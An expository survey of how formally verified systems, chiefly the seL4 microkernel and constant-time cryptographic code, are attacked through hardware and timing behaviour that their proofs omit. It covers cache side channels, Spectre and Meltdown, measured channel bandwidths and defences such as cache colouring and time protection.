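# Attacks on formally verified systems through the layers their proofs leave out

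## What a proof about a system covers and what it assumes

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or a piece of hardware has some stated property. Unlike testing, which tries a selection of inputs, a proof covers every input. Researchers have carried out such proofs for operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and communication protocols, where one mistake can give an attacker control of a whole machine. But the proofs apply to a mathematical description that omits features of a real computer, such as variations in how long instructions take, occasional memory-chip failures and the way somebody configures the machine. An attacker who cannot break the property within the description can still try to exploit the features it omits.

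A proof of this kind needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. It also needs a formal model, a mathematical description of the program, the hardware and the attacker. People then write the proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step against the rules of logic. One example is the correctness proof of the seL4 microkernel, which a team at the Australian research organisation NICTA finished in 2009.

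### The correctness proof of seL4

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with access to all the hardware, so an error there can undo the protection of everything else. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel designed to be small, and in 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. It provides threads, message passing, control over memory, and capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that give a program the right to use an object. Device drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs.

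*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes one kernel at three levels of detail. The most abstract is a specification of about 4,900 lines, written for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which defines what each system call does but not how the kernel does it. The next is an executable specification of 13,000 lines, which adds the data structures and algorithms. The most detailed is the C code, which the team read into Isabelle/HOL using a mathematical account of what C statements mean.

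Refinement connects the levels: the specification must allow every behaviour of the code. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4*, a 2013 paper that built on the correctness proof, write this as a formula. Let A be the specification, C the code, s a starting state and e a sequence of events such as system calls and interrupts. Then

for all s and e: execution(C, s, e) ⊆ execution(A, s, e)

where execution(…) is the set of observable states that the system can reach. The formula asks for a subset because a specification may leave a choice open, which the code then settles.

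Nobody can check this by trying every sequence, so the 2009 team used forward simulation. They defined a relation R between states of the code and states of the specification. They then showed that for every step the code can take, the specification has a matching step after which R holds again. If R holds at the start, it therefore holds after any number of steps. They did this once between the two specifications and once between the executable specification and the C code, and the two results chain together. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. The whole proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools.

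The model allows programs outside the kernel to do anything with the memory they can reach, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. According to Klein's *Correct OS kernel?* (2009), the theorem rules out buffer overflows, code injection and null pointer use in the kernel, as well as system calls that fail to return. Ordinary use and debugging had found 16 bugs in the C code. The verification then found 144 more, although students had been using the code without trouble. Most were typos or similar slips, but nearly all could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

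The theorem cannot show that the specification is right. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say the code now has precisely the bugs that the specification has. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the code and much easier to reason about. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open whether the specified behaviour keeps information confidential. When asked whether the team had proved seL4 secure, Klein answered "Not yet, really", since security must first be defined.

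### Noninterference and what the attacker can observe

For secrecy the usual definition is noninterference: changing a secret never changes anything the attacker can observe in the model. In symbols,

for all secrets s₀ and s₁, and all attacker actions a: view(run(s₀, a)) = view(run(s₁, a))

Here run(s, a) is everything that happens when the system holds secret s and the attacker does a, and view keeps the part the attacker can observe. If the equation holds, the attacker observes the same things whichever secret the system holds, and so learns nothing about it.

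Proving that a system keeps a secret from an attacker requires comparing two runs in which the secret differs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) that a single run can show that an attacker's memory changed, but not what the attacker learned from the change. They trace this security property to Goguen and Meseguer's 1982 work.

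The version proved for seL4 divides the system into partitions and has a policy for which partition may send information to which. For any partition P, if two states of the system agree on everything P can observe, on the scheduler's data, and on the currently running partition when the policy lets it send to P, then after one step they must still agree on everything P can observe, however much they differ elsewhere. Extending this condition over many steps gives the full property, which also handles policies that let secret data reach a public partition only through a trusted intermediary.

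A proof of functional correctness does not guarantee secrecy. In an example from the same 2014 paper, a specification lets the kernel set a public variable to either 0 or 1, and the code chooses the value according to a secret. The specification allows both values, so refinement holds even though the code leaks the secret. The team had to remove from seL4's specification every open choice whose outcome a partition could observe, then repair the correctness proof to match.

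The weak point is the function view, because an observation it omits cannot make the two sides of the equation differ. Suppose view returns the contents of registers and memory, and two runs leave identical contents but one takes twice as long. The equation still holds, but an attacker with a clock learns something from the difference in time. *Time Protection* (2018) describes the traditional distinction between storage channels, which leak through stored values, and timing channels, which leak through how long things take and need a shared notion of time. The seL4 proof rules out the storage channels that pass through any machine state the kernel touches. Murray and colleagues let programs in their model count ticks of the system timer but measure nothing finer, so the result does not cover seL4's timing leaks.

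A proof can also miss storage channels. The 2013 paper warned that the proof might still hold on a processor with extra registers that the kernel neither read nor cleared. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) recount in *BP* that within a month of the team writing this, Anna Lyons found such a channel on the processor family for which they had verified seL4. ARM processors keep a small piece of state that supports atomic updates to memory, and the kernel did not reset it when switching between threads. One thread could conceivably use it to send signals to a thread from which the kernel was supposed to isolate it. The model omitted this state because the kernel never used it, and the theorem remained true despite the channel.

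### The published list of assumptions

*What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions seL4's developers make. Three proofs depend on them: functional correctness, integrity (a program cannot change data without authorisation) and confidentiality (the noninterference result). The two security proofs build on the correctness proof and inherit its assumptions, so nearly everything on the list applies to all three.

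The proof leaves out some of the kernel's own code. About 340 lines of handwritten ARM assembly, down from 600 in 2009, switch the processor into and out of the kernel and operate hardware directly. If one of those lines restored the wrong register when returning to a program, no proof about the C code would reveal it. Another 1,200 or so lines of boot code run before the theorem applies. The proof assumes that the kernel is already in memory and in a consistent state. It shows that every later step preserves that consistency, but something outside the proof has to establish it.

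The proof also assumes that the hardware behaves as the model predicts, has not been tampered with, and runs within its operating conditions. This assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Klein and colleagues reported in 2014 that one development board often delivered spurious interrupts, although in their model interrupts that the kernel has switched off never arrive. Under that model, the code for handling them was dead code and should have been deleted.

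The kernel must flush the caches, which hold fast copies of recently used memory, and the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), which holds recent translations from the addresses that programs use to physical ones, at the right moments. The model leaves out both, so the developers assume that the assembly code manages them correctly and that doing so has no other effect on the kernel. In 2009 they relied on conventional testing for this.

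The proofs fully cover how the kernel uses virtual memory, a form of address translation, to keep programs apart. The kernel's own reads and writes go through the same translation, but for these the developers wrote down by hand the conditions that make memory behave normally, then proved that the kernel meets them. The proof assistant would not have detected a missing condition. The seL4 project acknowledges that this part has a lower degree of assurance than the rest.

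Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device such as a network card read and write memory without going through the processor. The proofs assume that no device uses DMA, or that any device using it is well behaved. A driver outside the kernel normally cannot break the kernel, but one that controls a DMA device can direct that device to overwrite it, so somebody must verify the driver too.

Side channels affect only the confidentiality proof, which assumes that the hardware model captures every relevant channel of information. The developers acknowledge that the model does not, so the proof covers only the channels it includes. The correctness and integrity proofs still hold, because a program that learns a secret by timing the cache has not changed what the kernel does.

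The security proofs also assume that the system is configured according to its access policy. The confidentiality proof further assumes that every interrupt except the timer's is switched off and that no partition can destroy a communication channel it shares with another partition.

In 2009, the proof assumed that the compiler and linker were correct. On supported configurations, an automatic tool now checks the compiled program against the C code, so users must trust the tool instead of the compiler. The developers separately list two further assumptions, that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle/HOL checked this proof correctly. They advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions first.

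They also describe the list as exhaustive, and say that a reviewer can examine a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code. That is plainly right for the assembly and the boot code. It is less convincing for the hardware, where a single line covers a very large number of facts, and the state that Lyons found had gone unnoticed among them. Murray and van Oorschot give another example, from a separate proof by Khakpour and colleagues about isolation on ARM processors. That proof relies on a processor model of about 7,000 lines. Where ARM's manual says that an instruction's result is unknown and may vary from moment to moment, the model uses one fixed value. This probably doesn't undermine the isolation result, but one could almost certainly use the same model to prove that such an instruction always returns the same value, which is false of real chips. Whether a model is accurate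 enough depends on the property being proved.

### Three kinds of assumption, and what an attack refutes

Assumptions also differ in who can do anything about them. Murray and van Oorschot distinguish three kinds. Environmental assumptions are deployment conditions that the system's owner controls, such as which interrupts are enabled. Attacker expectations cover things the owner cannot control, such as whether an attacker has a stopwatch. Domain hypotheses are supposed facts about the world, above all that hardware performs to its specification. One reason to keep attacker expectations separate is that researchers can always make a proof go through by assuming a weaker attacker, which creates a moral hazard.

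seL4's list of assumptions includes deployment conditions (the interrupt settings and the absence of DMA devices), a domain hypothesis (correct hardware), and a side-channel assumption that is mostly an expectation about the attacker. The assumptions about handwritten assembly and boot code are harder to classify, because the developers could verify this software but have so far chosen to review it by hand.

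Murray and van Oorschot argue that a successful attack refutes the empirical claim that a real machine is secure, but not the proof. A proof is a deduction about a model, so if it is sound, no observation of the world can overturn it. Rowhammer, for instance, flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells, which contradicts the assumption that a cell changes only when something writes to it. Spectre, which exploits instructions that a processor executes on a guess, similarly showed that certain models of the cache no longer supported conclusions about real chips.

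This reasoning preserves the theorem but concedes that the theorem alone never established the security of any deployed system. Most of the public is unaware of that limit. A count in February 2018 found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words like "unhackable" or "bug free". Even experts have to work to understand what has been proved. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, said he had needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

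### Where the proof directs attention

Klein says verification benefits a system's owner by taking 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation". That figure matches the kernel's 8,700 lines less the boot code. Anyone who wants to attack or defend the proved properties then has to look at the proof's assumptions.

The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects in the kernel's verified code in the more than 15 years since the proof. Even in verified configurations, however, it has found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about compilers and hardware. These defects are more informative than the clean record of the verified code, because a sound proof rules out defects there unless an assumption fails, and the developers would then attribute the defect to the assumption. The record lists defects that developers found rather than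 attacks that somebody carried out.

Klein's account works only if someone checks the proof's assumptions. Murray and van Oorschot observe that few people outside certification laboratories have any incentive to check whether those assumptions hold in a given deployment. No one knows how to measure how much value a proof keeps when one of its many assumptions fails. Murray and van Oorschot expect it to keep some, and the split between confidentiality and the other two properties supports this, at least for side channels. The table lists each unmodeled layer with the assumption it breaks, using seL4's proofs as the example.

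| Unmodeled layer | Assumption it breaks | Proofs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Execution time and shared caches | The model contains every channel an attacker can observe | Confidentiality |
| Speculative execution | Instructions run on a wrong guess leave nothing for an attacker to observe | Confidentiality |
| Processor state the kernel never uses | Programs can read only the registers and memory in the model | Confidentiality |
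| Memory faults, tampering, overheating | Hardware behaves as the model predicts | All three |
| Cache and TLB management | The kernel flushes both correctly, with no other effect on its behaviour | All three |
| Handwritten assembly | About 340 lines do what the model says they do | All three |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines leave the kernel in a consistent state | All three |
| The kernel's own use of virtual memory | The developers' handwritten conditions are complete | All three |
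| Devices with DMA | No device overwrites memory behind the processor's back | All three |
| Compiler and linker | The compiled program behaves as the C model does | All three, where no binary proof exists |
| Configuration | The running system matches its access policy and the required settings | Integrity and confidentiality |
| Logic and proof assistant | The logic is consistent and the checker made no mistake | All three |

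## Timing and cache channels in verified kernels

A program's speed depends partly on what ran before it on the same processor. The confidentiality proof for seL4 leaves out execution time, so two programs that the kernel keeps apart may still be able to communicate if one can slow the other down by an amount the other can measure, which the processor's caches make easy.

### How isolated programs communicate through a cache

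A cache holds memory in lines, which are blocks of 32 or 64 bytes on the chips described below. A line's address determines which set of slots it can occupy, and loading a line into a full set evicts another line. Two programs that share no memory can therefore still evict each other's lines.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes prime-and-probe, a typical way to exploit a shared cache. The receiving program reads a buffer big enough to fill the cache. It then waits while the kernel runs the sending program, which reads some of its own memory and so evicts some of the receiver's lines. When the receiver runs again, it rereads its buffer and times each read. A read is fast if the line is still in the cache and slow if the sender's data has replaced it. The sender can therefore encode a message by choosing which lines to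 evict.

A timing or cache channel is a covert channel if the sender leaks information on purpose, and a side channel if the sender is a victim that leaks it during its ordinary work. A kernel that runs untrusted code on secret data has to stop covert channels too, which is harder because the sender can deliberately make the signal clearer.

The receiver doesn't need a precise clock. In *The Last Mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) built a receiver for seL4 that counts how many cache lines it can touch before the kernel's timer interrupts it. The more lines the sender has evicted, the lower the count. On a 2012 Arm chip, each observation carried about 7 bits and took three one-millisecond time slices, a rate of about 2,400 bits per second.

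seL4's formal model leaves out the cache and gives a read no duration, so nobody can even state in it that a read was slow. The receiver's count does end up in ordinary memory, which the model includes. But Murray, Matichuk and colleagues assumed that a program's behaviour depends only on the registers and memory it can read. On a real chip, how far the program gets before the next timer tick also depends on the cache. Two runs with different secrets therefore end with the same count in the model and different counts on the machine.

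### The 2013 information-flow proof

The confidentiality proof took about 51 person-months of work over 21 months. About 26 of those person-months went on the security proofs, 23 on removing nondeterminism from the specification and 2 on a new scheduler. The proof is 27,756 lines of Isabelle/HOL, for a kernel of 8,830 lines of C. It accounts for malicious programs that work together and know the configuration and code of the entire system.

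The team found several channels, including some that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last capability to it disappears, so a program that deleted its own capability might learn whether another partition still held one. The team dealt with this by requiring the system's configuration to include a spare copy of every such capability where no partition can reach it. Apart from the scheduler and one minor change, they left the C code unchanged.

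The new scheduler gives each partition fixed time slices in a fixed order, so a secret cannot affect which partition runs next, though it can still affect when that partition starts. The kernel runs with interrupts switched off, so a program that makes a system call just before its slice ends can delay the switch. Murray and van Oorschot use this scheduler as an example of a change that made a proof possible but may have introduced timing channels.

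The 2013 paper lists timing channels through shared caches among those that "certainly exist" in seL4, and suggests flushing the caches or dividing them between partitions. The choice depends on how much performance an owner will give up, so the team left it to whoever deploys the system. They also doubted that anyone could fully close timing channels on modern commodity hardware, and thought one could at best reduce their bandwidth.

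### Storage channels outside the model

A proof that leaves out part of the processor can also miss channels that need no clock. Anna Lyons found one in seL4 that uses a piece of ARM state called the exclusive monitor. To update a shared value safely, a program reads it with the LDREX instruction, which sets the monitor. It then writes with STREX, which succeeds only if the monitor is still set and reports whether it did. Because seL4 did not clear the monitor between threads, one thread could set it or leave it alone, and the next could learn which by attempting a STREX.

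The seL4 team responded with another proof to find out whether the kernel had missed any similar state. They proved confidentiality over a model of the ARM instruction set that other researchers had already tested against real processors. Murray and van Oorschot think that a manual audit of the model might also have found any such state, but that the proof gave more confidence. The proof was complete but unpublished in 2018. This method can only find state that the instruction set architecture describes, and the architecture leaves most of the cache's behaviour to the manufacturer.

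Caches can leak through stored values as well as through time. In *Cache Storage Channels* (2016), Guanciale, Nemati and colleagues used the fact that, on some ARM processors, two virtual addresses can refer to the same physical memory while only one of them goes through the cache. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker writes 0 through the uncached address, then reads through the cached one, so that both memory and cache hold 0.
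2. The attacker writes 1 through the uncached address. Memory now holds 1 and the cache still holds 0.
3. The victim runs, and may or may not evict that line.
4. The attacker reads through the cached address. A 0 means the line stayed in the cache, and a 1 means the victim evicted it.

This reveals the same information as prime-and-probe, but the attacker reads it as a value, with little noise. The researchers used it to recover a 128-bit AES key from an encryption service running in TrustZone, ARM's protected execution mode, on a Raspberry Pi 2.

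Researchers also used mismatched cache settings to break the integrity of a hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine. Its developers had verified it against a model without caches. The hypervisor let each guest system prepare its own page tables, which control what memory the guest can reach, and checked them before use. The attacker arranged for the check to read a harmless entry from the cache while memory held a dangerous one. Once the harmless entry left the cache, the processor used the dangerous one. This failure is more serious than a leak because the guest could gain access to memory that it had been proved unable to reach.

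In 2018 Nemati and colleagues published a proof, checked in the HOL4 proof assistant, that existing countermeasures restore the hypervisor's integrity on a model that includes caches. These countermeasures include flushing the relevant cache lines before checking a page table and stopping guests from reaching page-table memory through uncached addresses. The proof uses a generic hardware model, so someone must still show that a given chip fits it.

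### Measurements on six processors

In 2014 the seL4 researchers thought proof could not deal with timing channels, so Cock and colleagues measured them, collecting about 2,000 hours of observations. They tested the cache channel on six processors released between 2005 and 2012, five with Arm cores and one from Intel, using a sender that cooperated with the receiver. They tried two countermeasures.

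Cache colouring divides the cache between partitions by having the kernel control which physical pages each program gets. Some of the address bits that select a cache set are also part of the page number, so pages that differ in those bits never share a set. The Exynos4412, the newest chip tested, has four such bits, which give the kernel 16 "colours" to divide among partitions. The small first-level (L1) caches on these chips can't be coloured, so the kernel flushes them when it switches partitions.

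Instruction-based scheduling ends each time slice after a fixed number of instructions, so a receiver that counts its own progress to measure time should always get the same count. This only helps if the receiver has no other source of time, such as a network connection.

| Processor and year of release | No countermeasure (bits/s) | Instruction-based scheduling (bits/s) | Cache colouring (bits/s) |
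|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31, Arm (2005) | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| E6550, Intel (2007) | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730, Arm (2010) | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358, Arm (2011) | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| iMX.6, Arm (2011) | 2,100 | not reported | 12 |
| Exynos4412, Arm (2012) | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

Instruction-based scheduling almost closed the channel on the oldest chip, but on the newest, the Exynos, it cut the bandwidth only by a factor of six because the timing of interrupts was slightly imprecise. The receiver's loop took 10 instructions and the slice lasted 100,000, so the receiver should have touched exactly 10,000 lines. But the Exynos seemed to delay the interrupt until the stream of instructions paused. Cache misses cause such pauses, so the delay shrank from about 120 cycles to about 40 as the sender evicted more lines.

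Colouring worked better on the Exynos, but it left a detectable channel on every chip. Part of the remaining leakage came from address translations in the TLB, which colouring does not divide. Flushing the TLB on the Exynos reduced the channel only from 27 to 25 bits per second, and the team could not find the source of the rest. At 25 bits per second, a cooperating sender could in theory leak a 1,024-bit key in about 41 seconds.

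The researchers report that defences tend to be weaker on newer processors, but a chip's complexity seems to matter more than its age. Both countermeasures worked less well on the Intel chip from 2007 than on the simpler Arm chips from 2010 and 2011.

A low measured bandwidth also did not reliably show that a channel was small. On the AM3358, colouring had apparently reduced the channel to 5 bits per second, but the team measured 2,900 when they also recorded the processor's cycle count. The time at which the kernel interrupted the receiver varied by perhaps a few cycles, and this determined whether one of the receiver's loops ended at once or ran for a whole extra slice, which made a tiny signal very easy to read. The team also found that the chip's cycle counter missed a cycle whenever the processor mispredicted a branch. This created a previously unreported channel of 1,100 bits per second,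 which a kernel can close by giving each program a virtual counter.

The third countermeasure, scheduled delivery, has seL4 hold each reply until a set time. It defends against attackers elsewhere on the network, who have their own clocks. It was tested against Lucky Thirteen, an attack on the OpenSSL encryption library that distinguishes two encrypted messages by how long a server takes to reject altered packets. Against the vulnerable version of OpenSSL, an attacker on an adjacent machine guessed correctly almost every time. Over the distance from Oregon to Sydney, a guess from a single observation was still right about 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. With OpenSSL's own fix, which aimed to make the code take constant time, the adjacent attacker was right 62% of the time. With scheduled delivery instead, the figure was 57%, and the defence used less processor time than OpenSSL's fix.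 But scheduled delivery reduced maximum throughput in the simplest configuration, and it did not close the channel completely.

### Time protection

These results pushed the seL4 researchers towards a more systematic defence. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues argue that an operating system should isolate programs in time as it already isolates them in memory. Programs interfere through shared hardware, so the kernel must either divide each resource between partitions or reset it before the next partition runs. They set out five requirements:

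- The kernel flushes all state inside the processor core when it switches partitions.
- Each partition has its own copy of the kernel's code, its stack and as much of its data as possible.
- The kernel accesses any data that remains shared in a way that does not depend on secrets.
- Every flush takes the same time, because the kernel waits until the longest possible flush would have finished.
- Each partition receives only its own interrupts, apart from the timer's.

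One experiment shows why each program needs its own copy of the kernel. The researchers gave two programs separate cache colours but let them share one kernel. The sender signalled by making one of three system calls or doing nothing, and the receiver watched the cache sets that the kernel's code used. This channel carried 395 bits per second, or 0.79 bits per symbol. Giving each program its own copy of the kernel reduced it to 0.0006 bits per symbol, which the researchers consider closed or negligible.

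Waiting after a flush is necessary because the flush writes modified data back to memory, which takes longer if the previous program modified more. Without the wait, the time the flush takes would itself be a channel.

On the Arm chip tested, every remaining signal was small enough to be consistent with no leak. On an Intel Haswell chip, the channel through the second-level (L2) cache fell from 2.7 bits to about 0.05 bits per symbol, but that is still more than ten times what sampling noise could explain. The Intel chip also had no instruction for emptying only the L1 caches, so the kernel had to fill them with other data, a method that depends on undocumented details of how the chip selects lines to evict. Flushing and refilling the L1 caches took at most 45 microseconds, which is short compared with typical time slices of 10 to 100 milliseconds.

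Software can't supply the missing flushes. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the x86 and Arm processors Ge evaluated had no way to flush many parts of the core. The kernel couldn't disable some of those parts either, so some channels were impossible to close. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* that software can divide the outer caches efficiently but needs new hardware support for state inside the core. They added an instruction called fence.t to CVA6, an open-source RISC-V core. It resets all the hidden state in the core and then waits for a set minimum time. Buckley and colleagues report that it adds 0.4% to the silicon and takes no longer than flushing the L1 data cache.

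### A proof without a model of the cache

Predicting exact timings would require a detailed model of the processor, which manufacturers don't publish and would be far too complex to reason about. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (Heiser et al., 2019) proposes a method that avoids predicting them. If every resource that affects timing is either divided or reset, one can show that no secret remains in any resource the attacker can reach by reasoning about stored state instead of exact timings.

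Buckley and colleagues found this harder to carry out than it sounds, because the state of a cache depends on the order in which a program accesses memory. The kernel's specification does not contain that order, and processors may rearrange it. They therefore replace the exact sequence with a touched-address set T, which contains every address that the kernel might access while it works for a partition P. The main condition, leaving aside a little shared kernel data, is

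physical(T) ⊆ memory(P)

where physical(T) is the set of physical addresses that T refers to and memory(P) is the memory that belongs to P. The proof then covers every possible sequence of accesses within T, so it does not matter which one the hardware performs. It also does no harm if T is too large, as long as it stays within the partition's memory.

The model extends seL4's existing model with state that the kernel can flush, state that it can divide between partitions, and a clock. Suppose partition B holds a secret and partition A runs next. The proof assumes B has left traces of the secret in all flushable state, in its own share of the outer cache, and in the current time. During the switch, the kernel resets the flushable state to a fixed value and waits until a fixed time. It also flushes any cache lines that shared kernel data could affect. The secret then remains only in B's share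 of the cache, which A cannot observe.

Under the resulting theorem, a kernel's confidentiality still holds when the model includes caches and time, provided that the kernel satisfies an adapted version of seL4's confidentiality property, keeps its accesses within the current partition's memory and switches partitions correctly. Buckley and colleagues have checked the theorem in Isabelle/HOL, but they had not yet shown that seL4 itself meets these conditions.

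The theorem is also limited to one core running one thread at a time, with complete isolation between partitions, so it does not cover programs on different cores competing for the memory bus. It does not cover leaks through power consumption or temperature either. It also cannot protect a program whose own algorithm takes longer for some secrets than for others and then reveals the delay in its replies.

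### The state of the proof in 2026

Connecting this theorem to seL4 has been difficult. seL4's existing proofs often rely on memory reads changing nothing in the model, but the original plan was to record each address in T as the kernel touched it, so reads would change the model's state. In a September 2026 talk, *Where are we with Time Protection?*, Sison counted more than 685 broken proof steps beyond those the team had already repaired, with an unknown number still to come at lower levels.

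The team has since changed its approach and now fixes the set of permitted addresses in advance. It aims to prove the invariant that the kernel's references to objects never point outside that set. The team is still working on the proof for seL4's abstract specification and on carrying it down to the C code. As of September 2026, researchers have proved that time protection works for a kernel with certain properties, but not that seL4 has all of them.

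Memory shared between partitions can also create a timing channel. Suppose a system should let data pass from S to T but never back. If they share memory, T's reads alone can change what is in the cache, and S can detect this by timing its own accesses. In experiments, Varun Sethu found that copying the data between separate buffers removes the channel, with an overhead of roughly 19 to 34% per page. Loading the shared data into the cache in advance, as Ge and colleagues had done with shared kernel data, did not stop the leak when the buffer was too large, because the cache evicted lines more or less at random. The researchers are now using the Cheshire RISC-V platform, whose outer cache can be divided into shares that the kernel can size and flush individually. They were still adding the fixed waiting time that this flush needs.

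Even a finished proof will hold only if the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. The fence.t instruction must reset all hidden state in the core, and the time this takes must depend only on state inside the core. The time to reach an address in the outer cache must depend only on addresses that compete for the same space. The order of memory accesses must depend only on state that the running partition is allowed to observe. A cache that chose which line to evict using one counter shared by all partitions would violate these assumptions unless the kernel could reset the counter.

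These guarantees are much more specific than the old assumption that the model contains every channel, and a chip designer could check a design against them. For CVA6, Buckley and colleagues cite experimental evidence from Wistoff and colleagues, who found that all known timing channels on the processor disappeared with fence.t. Cock and colleagues point out that such measurements can reveal a channel but can't rule out one too small to detect with the number of samples taken.

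## Speculative execution and other processor optimizations

Time protection leaves each program responsible for any secret-dependent delays in its own algorithm. Cryptographic libraries avoid these delays with constant-time code, in which branches, memory addresses and the inputs to variable-time instructions do not depend on secrets. Researchers have proved that several libraries follow this rule. The proofs assume that a processor leaks nothing else about a program's data, but attacks since 2018 have shown that real processors leak more.

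### Constant-time code and its leakage model

Each part of the rule deals with a known leak. A branch on a secret bit sends the program down one of two paths, which usually take different times and load different instructions into the cache. If a program uses a secret as an index into a table, an attacker can use prime-and-probe to learn roughly which entry the program read. Some instructions take longer for some operands. For example, *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a simple processor that needs 32 cycles for a division but only one if the divisor is 0 or 1.

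Programmers avoid secret branches by doing the same work in both cases. To choose between a and b according to a secret bit, a program can turn the bit into a mask m, which is all ones or all zeros, and compute

b ⊕ (m ∧ (a ⊕ b))

The result is `a` if the mask is all ones and `b` otherwise, and the processor runs the same instructions either way. Despite the name, constant-time code is allowed to take longer for a longer message, because the length is public.

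Proofs about such code don't need a clock. They use a leakage model, a list of what the attacker can observe at each step, which usually contains the direction of every branch, every memory address and the operands of variable-time instructions. Let leak(p, k) be everything on that list when the program runs with public input p and secret k. The program is constant-time if

for all p, k₀ and k₁: leak(p, k₀) = leak(p, k₁)

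This is noninterference with leak in place of view, and it has the same weakness, because a processor may reveal something that leak omits.

A proof's assumptions about processor timing can fail even without speculative execution. HACL\*, a formally verified cryptographic library, relies on multiplication taking constant time, but Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) point out in *Granite* that it does not on some Arm and older Intel-compatible processors. A separate problem is that a compiler can put back a branch that the programmer removed.

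### How Spectre gets past a bounds check

The instruction set architecture (ISA), the documented behaviour of a processor's instructions, describes a program as running one instruction after another. The microarchitecture, the processor's internal machinery, works differently. Fetching a value from main memory can take hundreds of cycles, so when a branch depends on such a value, the processor guesses which way the branch will go and carries on, which is called speculative execution. This saves time if the guess is right, but if it is wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back to the branch.

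Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed how to exploit it with code of this form:

```
if (x < length)
    y = table[data[x] * 256];
```

The attacker supplies x. The check on the first line is there to stop the program from reading past the end of the array called data, and according to the ISA it always does. The attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid values of x, so that the processor's branch predictor learns to expect the check to succeed.
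2. The attacker evicts length from the cache and picks an x so large that data[x] refers to a secret byte k elsewhere in the program's memory.
3. The processor has to wait for length. It guesses that the check will succeed, reads k, and then reads table[k × 256].
4. When length arrives, the processor finds that it guessed wrong and restores its registers. The line it loaded from table stays in the cache.
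5. The attacker times a read of table[n × 256] for each n from 0 to 255. The fast one reveals k.

Multiplying by 256 makes each value of k lead to a different cache line. An attacker who can't read table directly can use prime-and-probe instead. On an Intel Haswell laptop, unoptimised code read about 10 kilobytes per second, and the attack still worked with 188 simple instructions between the check and the reads. Kocher and colleagues confirmed the problem on Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

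Another variant of the attack doesn't need a bounds check. Many programs jump to an address held in memory or in a register, and the processor predicts that address too. By training the predictor from a separate program, an attacker can send the victim's speculative execution to any useful sequence of instructions already in the victim's memory.

Meltdown is simpler and faster than Spectre. Operating systems in 2018 typically kept the kernel's memory mapped into every program's address space and relied on the processor to block access. *Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) found that on Intel processors, instructions after a forbidden read could use its result before the block took effect. Those instructions could record the value in the cache, as in Spectre. An ordinary program could read kernel memory, and with it much or all of the machine's physical memory, at up to 503 kilobytes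 per second. The attack didn't depend on a kernel bug or on finding suitable code in the victim.

### What this meant for verified software

Like other side channels, Spectre and Meltdown did not affect seL4's proofs of functional correctness and integrity, or proofs that a cryptographic library computes the right function.

*Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) gives seL4 as an example of a system whose proved guarantee Spectre violated by breaking a property that nobody knew it needed. That claim seems too strong, since seL4's confidentiality theorem never covered timing channels, but Spectre made that exclusion matter more. Before Spectre, it was reasonable to think that a timing channel leaked only the data a program's own behaviour depended on. Spectre lets an attacker choose a byte that the victim would never otherwise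 have accessed and make the victim leak it.

Murray and van Oorschot give the example of a proof that a bounds-checked read affects only the parts of the cache that the program's own variables can occupy. Since January 2018, nobody has been able to rely on that conclusion for many modern processors.

Version 9.0.0 of seL4, released in April 2018, added defenses against Meltdown and Spectre, which exploit processor behavior that the kernel's formal model leaves out. On 64-bit x86 processors, it keeps most of the kernel out of user programs' address spaces, which blocks Meltdown. It also protects the kernel against Spectre on x86 by default, but it protects user programs from each other only if the system's owner turns on options that clear the processor's predictions whenever the kernel switches threads. A table of seL4 releases lists both mitigations as unverified in that version.

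Verified cryptography was worse off, because its constant-time proofs had been meant to protect against this kind of attacker. The bounds-check example is constant-time if x, length and the contents of both arrays are public. *SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, explains that it can still leak secrets from anywhere in the program's memory. An array access elsewhere in the same program could therefore leak a verified encryption routine's key, however much had been proved about the routine itself.

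### Speculative constant-time

Researchers then extended the leakage model to cover wrong guesses. They could have modelled the branch predictor, but manufacturers don't publish how their predictors work and change them from one chip to the next. Cauligi and Disselkoen (2019), in *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era*, and their co-authors instead put the predictor under the attacker's control. Let d be the attacker's list of choices about how each prediction turns out. A program is speculatively constant-time if

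for all p, k₀, k₁ and d: leak(p, k₀, d) = leak(p, k₁, d)

where leak now includes the branches and addresses of instructions that the processor later discards. Ordinary constant-time is the special case in which every prediction is correct. The bounds-check code passes the ordinary test but fails this one. If d says to mispredict the check, the second read goes to table[k × 256], and that address differs for different values of k.

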